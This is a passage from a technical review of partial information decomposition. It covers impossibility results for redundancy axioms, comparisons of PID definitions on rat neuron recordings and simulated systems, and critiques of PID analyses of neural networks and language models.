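Adding more sources does not make the properties compatible, because the same argument works if the target stays the same and step 2 counts only X1, X2 and X3. Rauh and colleagues had stated the result for three or more sources but proved it only for three. They also assumed monotonicity and full identity for groups of sources, and they relabelled the target without listing invariance as an assumption.

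Their longer proof has the advantage of locating the negative atom. X2 and X3 together determine X1, so full identity gives X1 and the pair (X2,X3) 1 bit of redundancy. This puts 1 bit at {1}{23}, and by symmetry 1 bit each at {2}{13} and {3}{12}. The redundancy among the three pairs of sources cannot exceed the total of 2 bits, so the atom at {12}{13}{23} is at most 2 − 3 = −1 bit. Definitions that reject independent identity divide the 2 bits differently:

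| Who can provide the information | I_min, MMI, I_pm | I_sx | Full identity and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three sources | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either of two particular sources (three atoms) | 0 each | 0.415 each | 0 each |
| One source, or the other two jointly (three atoms) | 0 each | 0.170 each | 1 each |
| Any two sources jointly | 1 | 0.245 | −1 or less |

I_min, MMI and I_pm avoid the negative atom because they count one bit as shared by all three sources, even though any two of the sources are independent. I_sx has no negative atoms here, but it can produce them in other systems.

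The XOR copy is redundant in the sense that one can lose any one source and still know the whole target, but no two sources hold the same bit. Liardi and colleagues describe this as redundancy at the level of the triplet, which cannot arise with two sources. They cite Johannes Rauh's later observation that the system has a bit of redundant information that is not shared and does not belong at any particular atom of the lattice.

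The theorem needs all three of its assumptions (local positivity, full identity and re-encoding invariance), because Matthias and colleagues found a decomposition that satisfies both assumptions in each pair. It also needs a third source, because BROJA satisfies all three assumptions when there are only two.

### One target, two orders

With two sources, local positivity, the target chain rule and re-encoding invariance conflict. Matthias and colleagues take X1 and X2 to be independent fair bits, let Z be their XOR, and use the target (X1,Z). Under the chain rule, one can calculate the redundancy about this target starting with either component.

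Under local positivity, the redundancy between two sources is at least their co-information with the target and at most the smaller of their mutual informations with the target. Matthias and colleagues show that these limits also hold after conditioning on another variable and for any two sources within a larger set.

Starting with X1, the chain rule gives

I∩(X1,X2; (X1,Z)) = I∩(X1,X2; X1) + I∩(X1,X2; Z|X1).

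The first term is at most I(X2;X1), which is zero because the sources are independent. The second term is at most I(X1;Z|X1), which is zero because no uncertainty about X1 remains once it is known. The redundancy is therefore 0 bits.

Starting with Z, the chain rule gives

I∩(X1,X2; (Z,X1)) = I∩(X1,X2; Z) + I∩(X1,X2; X1|Z).

The first term is zero because neither source alone provides any information about their XOR. In the second term, Z is known, so each source determines the other. Both sources then provide the full bit about X1, and the two together also provide 1 bit. The lower limit is

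I(X1;X1|Z) + I(X2;X1|Z) − I(X1,X2;X1|Z) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

The redundancy is therefore at least 1 bit. But (X1,Z) and (Z,X1) differ only in the order of their components, so re-encoding invariance requires the same redundancy for both. This is a contradiction, and adding sources would not remove it.

The main definitions handle this target as follows, in bits:

| | Calculated directly | X1 first | Z first |
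|---|---|---|---|
| I_min, MMI | 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 |
| BROJA, I_dep, I_ccs | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 |
| I_pm | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1 |
| I_sx | 0.415 | 0.415 + 0 | −0.585 + 1 |

I_pm and I_sx give the same answer in every column, as the chain rule requires. They do so by assigning redundancy where one would expect none, as they did earlier when one source was an exact copy of the target and the other was an unrelated coin toss.

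Matthias and colleagues prove that any definition with the chain rule and re-encoding invariance must violate one of two consequences of local positivity, even if it allows negative atoms. The first is that a source independent of the target shares no information about it. The second is that two sources that each determine the target share all of it. I_ccs allows negative atoms but satisfies both conditions, so it cannot satisfy the chain rule.

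Liardi and colleagues independently found that the chain rule conflicts with Williams and Beer's axioms. Their proof gets its upper bounds from monotonicity. They read the part of that axiom that says when redundancy stays unchanged as also covering a source that determines another source on the list. Once Z is known, X2 determines X1, so X2 can be dropped from the list, which leaves I(X1;X1|Z) = 1 bit. The proof also assumes that the order of the target's components makes no difference. It assumes nothing about the sign of synergy, so a definition that keeps redundancy monotonic but lets synergy go negative still cannot satisfy the chain rule.

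Their explanation is that learning part of the target can change how the sources relate to each other. Learning Z turns two independent bits into copies, while learning X1 turns one of them into a constant. Mutual information does not have this problem because it involves only one source, or one group treated as a single source.

The chain rule is also closely tied to full identity. If the target is (X1,X2), the rule gives

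I∩(X1,X2; (X1,X2)) = I∩(X1,X2; X1) + I∩(X1,X2; X2|X1).

Under local positivity, both limits on the first term equal I(X1;X2) and both limits on the second equal zero, so full identity follows from local positivity and the chain rule. Rejecting full identity therefore would not remove the conflict between these three properties, which Finn and Lizier had already proved using the target (X1,Z). They had taken the conflict as a sign of trouble with the identity property.

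Both counterexamples use discrete variables, and Matthias and colleagues leave open whether a definition for continuous variables only could avoid the conflicts. For the chain rule, a noisy version of the same example shows that the conflict remains for any definition that covers Gaussian variables. Let X1 and X2 be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Let Y1 be X1 plus noise and Y2 be X1 + X2 plus noise, where each noise term has variance 0.1. Applying the chain rule to Y1 first gives a redundancy of at most I(X2;Y1) + I(X1;Y2|Y1) = 0 + 0.057 bit. Applying it to Y2 first gives a redundancy of at least I(X2;Y1|Y2) = 0.854 bit, because X2 adds nothing about Y1 once X1 is known.

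The XOR copy has no Gaussian version. If jointly Gaussian variables are pairwise independent, they are mutually independent, so none of them can be determined by the others. A continuous variable also provides infinite information about an exact copy of itself, so one would first have to restate the identity properties. Neither theorem rules out a definition that has all the properties on some restricted class of distributions.

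### Which definitions have which properties

Liardi and colleagues checked 19 definitions against about 20 properties and supplied a proof or counterexample wherever the literature had none. For the definitions compared above, the results are:

| | Non-negative with two sources | Non-negative with three or more | Independent identity | Full identity | Target chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
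| I_min, MMI | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| BROJA, I_dep | yes | not defined | yes | yes | no |
| I_ccs | no | no | yes | no | no |
| I_pm, I_sx | no | no | no | no | yes |

All of them satisfy re-encoding invariance. No row has both non-negative atoms for three or more sources and independent identity, and none has both non-negative atoms and the chain rule, as the theorems imply.

Of the 19 definitions, 10 guarantee non-negative atoms for two sources, 8 satisfy full identity, and 14 satisfy monotonicity. Only I_pm and I_sx satisfy the chain rule. Eight definitions, including BROJA, I_dep and the formula of Lyu and colleagues, give a full decomposition only for two sources. None satisfies strong symmetry, the requirement that swapping a source with the target leaves redundancy unchanged.

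BROJA satisfies the most properties (16) and I_ccs the fewest (5). These counts are a poor measure of quality because many of the properties overlap. For example, monotonicity and self-redundancy together imply that redundancy is non-negative, so a definition that violates monotonicity tends to violate several properties at once.

Liardi and colleagues also entered the known theorems into Z3, an automatic theorem prover, and searched for the largest sets of properties that do not contradict each other:

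| Assumptions | Properties given up | Properties kept |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer's axioms, two sources | chain rule | 19 |
| Williams and Beer's axioms, any number of sources | chain rule, local positivity for three or more sources | 18 |
| The same, but keeping local positivity | chain rule, strong symmetry, re-encoding invariance | 17 |
| The same, but keeping local positivity | chain rule, strong symmetry, both identity properties | 16 |
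| No monotonicity | monotonicity in both its weak and strong forms, local positivity | 17 |

The prover can only detect conflicts that follow from the theorems it was given, so these numbers are upper limits. No existing definition reaches them, and Liardi and colleagues suspect there are more conflicts.

The AND gate shows that no definition can have all 19 properties, and the set of 18 fails for the same reason. The 19 include the Blackwell property, that a source has no unique information exactly when it is a garbling of the other, and target monotonicity, that adding a component to the target never lowers redundancy. When the target is the gate's output Y, the two inputs have identical channels, so the Blackwell property makes both unique informations zero and the redundancy 0.311 bit. Adding both inputs to the target gives (Y,X1,X2), which is a relabelling of (X1,X2), so re-encoding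 invariance and independent identity make the redundancy zero. This decrease violates target monotonicity. Rauh and colleagues used this example to show that BROJA lacks target monotonicity, but the argument applies to any definition with the Blackwell property, independent identity and re-encoding invariance.

### A system and its subsystems

Lyu and colleagues draw the more radical conclusion from the XOR copy that the problem lies in the lattice itself, and that choosing different properties will not solve it.

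One proof starts from the requirement that the decompositions of a system and its subsystems agree. I(X1;Y) must be the same whether one decomposes the information from X1 and X2 or from all three sources. Adding X3 should therefore only subdivide the existing atoms. The redundancy of X1 and X2 splits into a part shared with X3, at {1}{2}{3}, and a part not shared with X3, at {1}{2}. The unique information of X1 relative to X2 splits into the atoms at {1}{3}, {1}{23} and {1}.

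In the XOR copy, independent identity gives any two sources zero redundancy, so each has 1 bit of unique information relative to the other. In the three-source system, X1's bit must lie at {1}{23} or {1}, and the bits of X2 and X3 must lie at the corresponding atoms. These six atoms add up to 3 bits, but the sources together provide only 2. Lyu and colleagues attribute the excess to the lattice counting the same three-way relation under several labels.

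Liardi and colleagues object that this proof assumes local positivity without stating it. The six atoms add up to 3 bits, but the total also includes the other 12 atoms, so it is at least 3 bits only if those 12 sum to zero or more. If the atom at {12}{13}{23} is −1 bit, the total is 2 bits, as it should be. The objection is correct, and it reduces the result to the theorem of Rauh and colleagues.

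In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) then try to show, without choosing any axioms, that no other way of adding up the atoms would work either. They consider systems built from separate bits, in which every group of sources either determines a given bit of the target or has no information about it. Each bit then has an obvious place in the lattice. For example, a bit determined by X1 alone, and also by X2 and X3 jointly, belongs at {1}{23}.

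The proof uses two systems, each with a target of three bits, a, b and c. X1 holds a, X2 holds b and X3 holds c, and the other two sources together also determine each bit through an XOR. In one system the three bits are independent, so the sources provide 3 bits of information about the target. In the other, c is the XOR of a and b, so the sources provide only 2. Both systems have 1 bit at each of the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}, and 0 at every other atom. Since the atoms are identical and the totals differ, no formula can recover the total from the atoms.

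This argument depends on how one assigns values to atoms. Lyu and colleagues assign each bit separately and ignore any relation between bits with different labels, so in the second system they count 3 bits in a target that has only 2. A definition that computes atoms from a redundancy function by Möbius inversion avoids this problem because its atoms add up to the total by construction, but it would have to give the two systems different atoms, possibly including a negative one. The example does show that an atom's value cannot always be the amount of content that fits its label. This weakens the most natural interpretation of the atoms, even for definitions whose sums are correct.

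### Ways out and their costs

Ince (I_ccs), Finn and Lizier (I_pm), and Makkeh and colleagues (I_sx) accept negative atoms. This lets I_ccs satisfy independent identity with any number of sources. It lets I_pm and I_sx satisfy the chain rule, but only because these two measures also let a source share information that it does not have by itself. Matthias and colleagues, who include all three researchers who proposed I_sx, consider such sharing defensible if redundancy is understood as knowledge that several observers have in common. That knowledge can be misleading on average even when each observation alone is uninformative, as with XOR. They add that anyone who proposes negative atoms has to explain what those atoms mean.

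Users of I_min and MMI, as well as Mages and colleagues, keep atoms non-negative for any number of sources but give up independent identity, so they accept redundancy in the two-bit copy. Matthias and colleagues think identity should not be a universal requirement, because it concerns a special case and does not extend any property of mutual information. They agree that I_min treats equal amounts of information as the same information, but point out that I_sx violates identity without doing this.

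The chain rule is the property most often given up, and 17 of the 19 definitions do not satisfy it. With these definitions, a researcher cannot decompose the information about one feature of a stimulus, then the information about a second feature given the first, and add the results, because the sum would depend on the order of the features and might not match the decomposition for both together. The same applies to any target with several components, such as the joint future state of two attention heads.

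Chicharro would instead give up re-encoding invariance for the target, so the two-bit copy and the four-valued symbol could have different atoms. According to Liardi and colleagues, Chicharro also traced negative atoms to combining invariance with sources that determine parts of the target. Without invariance, independent identity and non-negative atoms can coexist for any number of sources.

Matthias and colleagues regard invariance as the least negotiable of the properties, because uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether one measures it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. They also constructed a decomposition that violates it. They apply I_min to the first component of the target, then to the second component given the first, and so on, and add the atoms. The decomposition is non-negative and satisfies the chain rule and full identity. For the target (X1,Z) it gives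 each source 1 bit of unique information, but for (Z,X1) it gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. A researcher could thus turn unique information into synergy by swapping two columns in a data file. Chicharro's proposal ties the atoms to the meaning of the components rather than their order.

Kolchinsky rejects the inclusion-exclusion principle, which in set theory gives the size of a union from the sizes of the sets and their overlaps. For information, it would give the union information, the amount that at least one source provides by itself. In the XOR copy, the three sources provide 1 bit each, and independent identity and monotonicity make all the overlaps zero. The principle then gives a union of 3 bits, more than the 2 bits that the sources provide together. Kolchinsky argues that the link between information and sets is only an analogy, so one should define redundancy and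 union information separately. Liardi and colleagues note that the oversized union is a contradiction only if one also requires non-negative atoms.

Kolchinsky's redundancy, unique information and synergy need not add up to the total mutual information, so Matthias and colleagues object that they are not a decomposition of it. If the three terms had their intended meanings, they would cover all the information exactly once. Each of Kolchinsky's quantities can still be useful on its own, but we can't use them to calculate what percentage of the total is synergy.

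Other researchers change the lattice. According to Liardi and colleagues, Nihat Ay and co-authors used cooperative game theory to build a lattice that allows both non-negative atoms and full identity, but it merges several of the redundancy atoms. Lyu and colleagues offer a smaller lattice for the case in which the target consists of the three sources themselves. It drops the eight atoms that no single source provides and keeps ten. The atoms at {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} must then be equal, and the total includes only two of them. For the XOR copy this gives 1 + 1 = 2 bits, as required. Lyu and colleagues know of no such rule for four or more variables. For larger systems they propose separate measures of unique and synergistic information. These measures do not use a lattice, so they do not provide a full decomposition.

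## Comparisons of the definitions on recorded and simulated data

The conflicts described so far arise in systems that researchers constructed to expose them, so the definitions could still agree on ordinary data. Riedl and Rosas write that many definitions agree in practical scenarios, and cite one earlier work. Liardi and colleagues write that a systematic empirical evaluation has not yet been done. In the few existing comparisons, the definitions give atoms of very different sizes. They lead to some of the same conclusions, but much of this agreement follows from the PID equations and would hold under almost any definition.

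### Recordings from fifteen neurons

Kay, Schulz and Phillips (2022), in *A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions*, applied BROJA, I_dep, I_ccs, I_pm and I_sx to recordings from 15 pyramidal neurons in layer 5b of the rat cortex. Input to these cells' basal dendrites, which are branches near the cell body, drives the cell directly. Input to the apical dendrites, at the far end of a long trunk, seems mainly to amplify the response to basal input. In the original experiment, Schulz and colleagues injected currents of varying strength at the cell body, to stand in for basal input, and at the apical dendrite. They then repeated the injections with baclofen, a drug that inhibits the apical dendrite.

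Kay and colleagues cut the recordings into windows of 120 milliseconds. They sorted each input into four equally common levels and the number of output spikes into 0, 1, and 2 or more. The sources are the two inputs and the target is the spike count. The total information varied between neurons, from 0.45 to 1.02 bits, so the atoms are percentages of the total. The medians without the drug were:

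| | R | Basal unique | Apical unique | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_dep | 5 | 52 | 10 | 32 |
| I_ccs | 7 | 48 | 7 | 34 |
| BROJA | 12 | 50 | 1 | 39 |
| I_sx | 38 | 19 | −24 | 65 |
| I_pm | 87 | −28 | −68 | 112 |

I_pm and I_sx give far more redundancy and synergy than the other three, and offset this with negative unique information. The synergy under I_pm exceeds the total information, which Kay and colleagues consider nonsensical. They recommend BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs for data of this type because the three give broadly similar results, which also fit what biologists expect of these cells.

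The similarity is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the definitions could differ only modestly on these data. The apical input alone provides a median of only 16% of the total information, and the co-information is negative for every neuron. Any non-negative definition must therefore put redundancy between zero and about 16% of the total, and median synergy between 27% and 39%. The median synergies from BROJA and I_dep could differ by at most 12 percentage points, and they differed by 6.

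Part of the result for I_pm follows from the binning. If both inputs have four equally common levels, every input value has a specificity of 2 bits. The redundancy of an outcome is then 2 bits minus the smaller of the two ambiguities, which equals the larger of the two pointwise informations. The average of the larger value cannot be below the average for either source, so the average redundancy is at least as large as either source's mutual information. Neither source can then have positive unique information, however the neuron responds. In the recordings, the basal unique information was negative for 14 of the 15 neurons. The exception is possible because the levels need not be exactly equally common.

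### The effect of the drug

The original experiment asked whether inhibiting the apical dendrite reduces synergy, which depends on changes within each neuron and not on absolute values. The median changes with baclofen, in percentage points, were:

| | Change in R | Change in S |
|---|---|---|
| BROJA | −7.4 | −14.9 |
| I_dep | −2.5 | −10.6 |
| I_ccs | −2.4 | −9.9 |
| I_pm | +2.5 | −6.5 |
| I_sx | +2.7 | −4.3 |

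Synergy fell by a statistically significant amount under all five definitions, and under four more that Kay and colleagues tested in an appendix: Harder and colleagues' measure, Kolchinsky's measure, Niu and Quinn's information-geometric measure, and I_min. Redundancy fell significantly under seven of the nine definitions, did not change significantly under I_pm, and rose significantly under I_sx. Two laboratories with the same recordings could therefore have published opposite conclusions about redundancy if they had used different definitions.

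The mutual informations alone explain most of the agreement on synergy. Under any non-negative definition, the median synergy must be at least 27% without the drug and at most 22% with it, so we can tell that it decreased without computing a PID. The pointwise definitions are not subject to these limits, so their agreement is further evidence of the decrease.

Redundancy is not similarly constrained. Its lower limit is zero in both conditions, although its upper limit falls from 16% to 5%. The increase under I_sx resembles the earlier example, where I_pm and I_sx gave redundancy between an exact copy of the target and an unrelated coin toss. Baclofen makes the apical input more like the coin toss and the basal input more informative. Under these two measures, these changes can leave redundancy the same or raise it.

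### A simulated neuron

Kay and colleagues also analysed a detailed computer model of such a neuron, built by Shai and colleagues. The number of basal inputs ran from 0 to 300 and the number of apical inputs from 0 to 200, both in steps of 10. This gives 651 combinations, which they treated as equally likely, with spike counts of 0, 1–2 and 3–4 as the target. The probabilities are known exactly, so the differences between definitions cannot come from a limited sample. As percentages of the total of 1.54 bits, the atoms are:

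| | R | Basal unique | Apical unique | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_ccs | 5 | 44 | 6 | 46 |
| I_dep | 6 | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| BROJA | 11 | 38 | 0 | 52 |
| I_sx | 31 | 17 | −20 | 72 |
| I_pm | 35 | 14 | −24 | 76 |

The definitions fall into the same two groups as before. The basal unique information under I_pm is now positive, because the basal input has 31 levels and the apical input only 21. When Kay and colleagues restricted both inputs to the same range, which gave them the same number of levels, I_pm mostly gave negative unique information for both. The sign of an atom can therefore depend on how many levels each input has.

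They then widened the ranges step by step. The apical input had more unique information with up to 140 basal inputs, and the basal input had more from 150 upwards. All five definitions show this switch, as they must, because the difference in unique information, U1 − U2, equals I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y) under every definition.

The biological question was whether the apical input amplifies the cell's response without driving it. Kay and colleagues took this to require little or no unique apical information, positive or negative, and some synergy or redundancy. The condition held for the most combinations of input ranges under BROJA, for fewer under I_dep and I_ccs, for several under I_pm and for none under I_sx. Results under all five definitions at least partly supported a related prediction, that synergy and redundancy decline as the basal input grows stronger.

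MMI was not among the definitions tested. It always gives the weaker source zero unique information, so it would have met the condition in all 15 recorded neurons, whatever the apical dendrite was doing. More generally, researchers who choose a definition because its results match their expectations about a cell cannot use those results as independent support for the expectations.

### How much of MMI's synergy is overlap

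Van Santen and colleagues compare definitions by a single number, the overlap δ, which is the smaller of redundancy and synergy. Since R − S equals the co-information C,

R = max(0, C) + δ and S = max(0, −C) + δ.

Setting δ = 0 gives redundancy and synergy their lowest admissible values and unique information its highest. This choice is the two-source form of Hi-Fi, a method for measuring how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The largest admissible overlap gives MMI. Van Santen and colleagues proved that the overlaps follow the order Hi-Fi ≤ I_dep ≤ BROJA ≤ MMI on every distribution, so finding this order in a data set is not an empirical result.

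How much the definitions differ depends on the data. In 800 random distributions, BROJA's median position was at the MMI end of the range for binary variables, but only 63% of the way to that end for variables with three values. I_dep was typically 13% to 23% of the way. The pointwise definitions produced a negative atom in 26% to 97% of the distributions, depending on the measure and the type of distribution. Conflicts between definitions are therefore common and not limited to a few logic gates.

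Van Santen and colleagues also simulated three families of systems. In the first, two binary sources have a random joint distribution, and the log-odds that Y = 1 are a + b1X1 + b2X2, with random coefficients. The second family adds an interaction term, cX1X2. The third consists of Gaussian variables with random correlations. They simulated about 600 systems in each binary family and 20,000 in the Gaussian one.

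| | Additive | With interaction | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems where MMI synergy exceeds 1% of the total | 86% | 97% | 90% |
| Systems where the lowest admissible synergy exceeds 1% | 38% | 61% | 60% |
| Average synergy, MMI | 17.5% | 29.5% | 29.9% |
| Average synergy, BROJA | 15.2% | 28.1% | 29.9% |
| Average synergy, I_dep | 7.2% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Average synergy, zero overlap | 6.9% | 18.1% | 20.9% |
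| Part of all MMI synergy that is overlap | 68% | 44% | 22% |

MMI thus finds synergy in most additive systems, and in 46% of them the synergy consists entirely of overlap. The 68% is the part of MMI's synergy that another non-negative definition could set to zero. It is not a rate of false synergy, because the reference point, zero overlap, is a convention that assumes redundancy and synergy never occur together. In the earlier system with a shared bit and an XOR, this convention gives neither, although the natural reading is one bit of each. Van Santen and colleagues acknowledge this failure. The 44% in the second family may therefore also include some genuine synergy that coexists with redundancy.

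The rest of the synergy does not prove that the sources interact either. In 38% of the additive systems, even the lowest admissible synergy was above 1% of the total. For example, suppose the log-odds of Y = 1 are β(X1 + X2 − 1.5), which is additive for every β. As β grows, the system approaches an AND gate. The lowest admissible synergy rises from 0.002 bit at β = 1 to 0.19 bit, and the MMI synergy rises from 0.04 to 0.5 bit. Whether the AND gate contains an interaction depends on the scale used to define "additive".

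Van Santen and colleagues isolate synergy that pairwise relations cannot produce by comparing the true distribution with the highest-entropy one that has the same three pairwise marginals. The difference in entropy is zero throughout the additive family and averages 0.018 bit in the family with an interaction. With 2,000 observations and a 5% threshold, a standard significance test for this difference gave false positives in 3.5% to 7% of samples from three additive systems. It detected the interaction in every sample from three systems where the difference was about 0.01 bit or more.

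### Errors that do not come from the definition

Two studies can also report different atoms because of how they estimate the probabilities. Estimates of mutual information are usually too high in small samples. For three variables with L values each and N observations, Van Santen and colleagues give the average error in the estimated co-information as approximately

−(L − 1)³ / (2N ln 2) bits.

With four values and 200 observations, this error is −0.10 bit. Because the co-information equals redundancy minus synergy, under every definition small samples make a system look more synergistic, or less redundant, than it is. The definitions share this error when researchers apply them to the same table of probabilities, as Kay and colleagues did, so it cannot explain why their atoms differ.

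The bias grows with the number of variables. When the target and both sources are Gaussian with ten components each, the estimated total information is about 1.7 bits too high on average with 100 samples and about 0.15 bit too high with 1,000. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) say in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* that they were the first to study this bias in PID estimates. They estimate BROJA for Gaussian variables by searching only among Gaussian distributions, which gives an upper limit on its unique information.

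Correcting the atoms is underdetermined in the same way as PID itself, because the known average errors in the three mutual informations don't determine how to correct four atoms. Venkatesh and colleagues assume that R + U1 + U2 is too high by the same proportion as the total. In simulations the corrected atoms came close to the true ones, even in small samples, but the researchers have no proof that this holds generally. The assumption implies that synergy is also too high by that proportion, so the correction changes the number of bits of synergy but not its percentage of the total.

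Treating data as Gaussian is another possible source of error. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this approximation on simulated spike counts, which follow a Poisson distribution, by comparing their Gaussian estimate with exact BROJA values. The two matched closely over a range of settings. MMI and a third definition, calculated with the same Gaussian approximation, were further from the exact BROJA values. In this test, the choice of definition affected the results more than the Gaussian approximation did.

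The choice of bins can create or hide disagreement between definitions. BROJA and MMI often agree for binary variables and less often for variables with three values, so researchers who split every measurement into "high" and "low" may see agreement that would disappear with finer bins.

Software errors can also affect the results. Van Santen and colleagues found that the BROJA routine in dit, a widely available library, stopped more than 0.001 bit short of the optimum in 24% to 65% of random distributions, depending on their type. The largest error was 0.21 bit, as big as many differences between definitions. Kay and colleagues calculated BROJA with a different program.

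### When agreement is evidence

The statement by Riedl and Rosas fits the direction of change in the neurons' synergy, but not the sizes of the atoms. In the recordings without the drug, the median redundancy under I_pm and I_sx is at least three times as high as under the other three definitions, and the median synergy is more than one and a half times as high. The 15 neurons are also a favourable case because their admissible range is narrow. In the additive family, MMI gives more than twice as much synergy on average as I_dep. Liardi and colleagues' caution therefore seems the better guide to data on which nobody has yet compared the definitions.

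Some agreement between the definitions is guaranteed. Van Santen and colleagues discuss a 2026 study of symptom networks by Hourican and colleagues, who found consistent qualitative patterns under five definitions. The definitions had to agree on whether redundancy or synergy dominates in a pair of variables, because that depends only on the sign of the co-information. They could have ranked the pairs differently by percentage of synergy, so consistency in that ranking is a real finding.

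Agreement also means little if two definitions rest on the same idea, as I_min and MMI do. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten language-model agents proposed integers that had to add up to a hidden number, and learned only whether their sum was too high or too low. One test used the present behaviour of two agents as the sources and their joint future behaviour as the target. Riedl and Rosas report positive synergy in this test, with results checked using both I_min and MMI.

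MMI and I_min both find synergy in Varley's pair of unconnected flipping bits, which is their most important weakness here. Two agents that merely follow their own habits could therefore pass the test under both definitions. BROJA and I_dep find no synergy in such a pair, so either would have been a more informative second measure. The experiment also controlled for each agent's dependence on its own past, which addresses the problem more directly than switching from MMI to I_min.

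Riedl and Rosas avoid having to choose a definition by looking for a case where the admissible range is very narrow. They consider people who answer questions with the help of an AI model. On the hardest questions, they argue, a person's unaided answers carry almost no information about the outcome. Redundancy is then close to zero under MMI and every other non-negative definition, so the synergy is nearly the same under all of them. The argument does not extend to I_pm and I_sx, under which there can be redundancy even when one source carries no information about the target.

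## What studies of neural networks measured, and with which definition

Studies of artificial neural networks seldom try a second definition. Only one of the five compared here did, and its two definitions share the same main weakness. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on logic and decision tasks. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) asked how many neurons of an image classifier one has to observe to learn something about an image's class.

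Three studies from 2026 examined large models released in 2025 or earlier. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* covers models that answer questions about images. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* looks for repetition in written reasoning. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads. All three avoid the growth in the number of atoms by using only two sources at a time.

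| Study | Sources | Target | Estimator | Definition | Second definition | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proca and colleagues | Two neurons of a layer, or two inputs | The whole next layer | Counts of binned activations; a Gaussian method for recurrent networks | MMI | I_min, except for recurrent networks | Synergy rises when tasks draw on more inputs; redundancy rises with dropout |
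| Ehrlich and colleagues | Five neurons of a layer | The correct class | Counts of quantised activations | I_sx | None | Fewer neurons are needed per piece of information as training proceeds |
| *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* | The image and the text, each as an average vector | The model's answer | A neural network that approximates the minimisation | BROJA | None | Synergy has a rank correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on one benchmark |
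| *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* | All earlier steps, and the current step | The final answer | Clustering, then exact minimisation | BROJA | None | 61.9% accuracy in detecting redundant steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Output sizes of two attention heads | The same two sizes one token later | Gaussian | MMI, within ΦID | None | Removing the heads with the most synergy costs the most accuracy |

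### Small networks that learn several tasks

Proca and colleagues first studied networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Each network learned either XOR or COPY (reproducing the first of two input bits). For every pair of neurons in a layer, they calculated what share of the pair's total information about the whole next layer was redundant and what share was synergistic, then averaged each share over the pairs.

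The researchers trained some networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. More dropout led to a larger share of redundancy in the hidden layers. They also removed neurons from trained networks, and accuracy fell faster when they started with the neurons that had the most synergy, especially in the XOR networks.

In a second experiment, agents in a simulated arena had to choose a direction based on the objects around them. Synergy rose when the rule changed from the XOR of two objects to the XOR of three, even though the agents never fully learned the new rule. Synergy did not change when the agents had to walk further for their reward. In a third experiment, recurrent networks, whose hidden layer feeds back into itself, learned two decision tasks in alternation. Synergy was higher when the tasks used different input channels than when they used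 the same one.

Proca and colleagues repeated the analyses from the first two experiments with I_min and found results consistent with those from MMI. This is a weak test because both definitions compare amounts of information and violate independent identity, so both find redundancy and synergy in two neurons that pass unrelated bits to the next layer. The researchers calculated their atoms with the dit library, which also includes BROJA, so they could have made a more informative comparison with that definition.

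They used only MMI for the recurrent networks, reasoning that it is very similar to I_min for Gaussian variables. But Barrett's proof that the two agree covers only targets that are a single number, not a layer of ten neurons.

The COPY networks show how much the definition matters. Without dropout, the inputs had redundant and synergistic information about the first hidden layer, and both fell as dropout increased. Proca and colleagues explain that dropout made the networks ignore the second input bit, which the task does not need. Suppose that the first layer at first stores both input bits, and later only the first:

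| | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits stored, MMI or I_min | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both bits stored, BROJA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the first bit stored, all three | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under BROJA, the same change is a loss of unique information from the second input. This matches the researchers' explanation better than a loss of redundancy and synergy does.

The rise in synergy in the arena has a similar alternative explanation. If we model the three objects as independent fair bits, and the agent's first layer stores two of them without combining them, MMI gives one pair of inputs a synergy share of 50% and the other two pairs none, for an average of 17%. If the layer stores all three, still without combining them, the average is 50%. Synergy can therefore rise as soon as the network starts storing a third input, which might be why it rose in agents that had not mastered the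 rule. The reported values also include pairs of neurons in later layers, where the network may actually combine some of the bits. BROJA would assign zero synergy to the stored bits in both cases, so any synergy it measured would come from combining.

Proca and colleagues set out to test whether recurrent networks handle two tasks with separate neurons for each task, which they associate with unique information, or with shared neurons whose joint activity matters, which they associate with synergy. But MMI counts half the information of two equally informative neurons as synergy even if they serve separate tasks. The higher synergy with two input channels is therefore compatible with either arrangement.

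The link between dropout and redundancy is better supported. As neurons change from unrelated to identical, the redundancy share rises from 50% to 100% under MMI and from 0% to 100% under BROJA. MMI redundancy can also rise because information becomes more evenly spread over unrelated neurons. But the networks trained with dropout also withstood the loss of more neurons, which suggests that their neurons duplicated information.

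A journal version followed in 2024. Three of the researchers, Fernando Rosas, Andrea Luppi and Pedro Mediano, also worked on the 2026 study that reported a "synergistic core" in language models.

### How many neurons hold the label

Analyzing neurons in pairs can give a misleading picture of a layer. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that information that seems to require two neurons may also be available from a third neuron outside the pair, and that analyzing pairs can't reveal synergy among three or more neurons. They therefore decomposed the information in whole layers, which limited them to layers of five neurons.

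They also trained their networks with only four or eight possible activation levels per neuron. With exact activations, almost every image produces its own pattern, so a layer's information about the class equals the entropy of the class and doesn't change with training. Proca and colleagues sorted exact activations into bins after training, which gives finite numbers, but these describe the bins rather than the information the network can use.

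Their summary measure is representational complexity:

C = Σ m(α) Π(α) / I(X1,...,Xn;Y).

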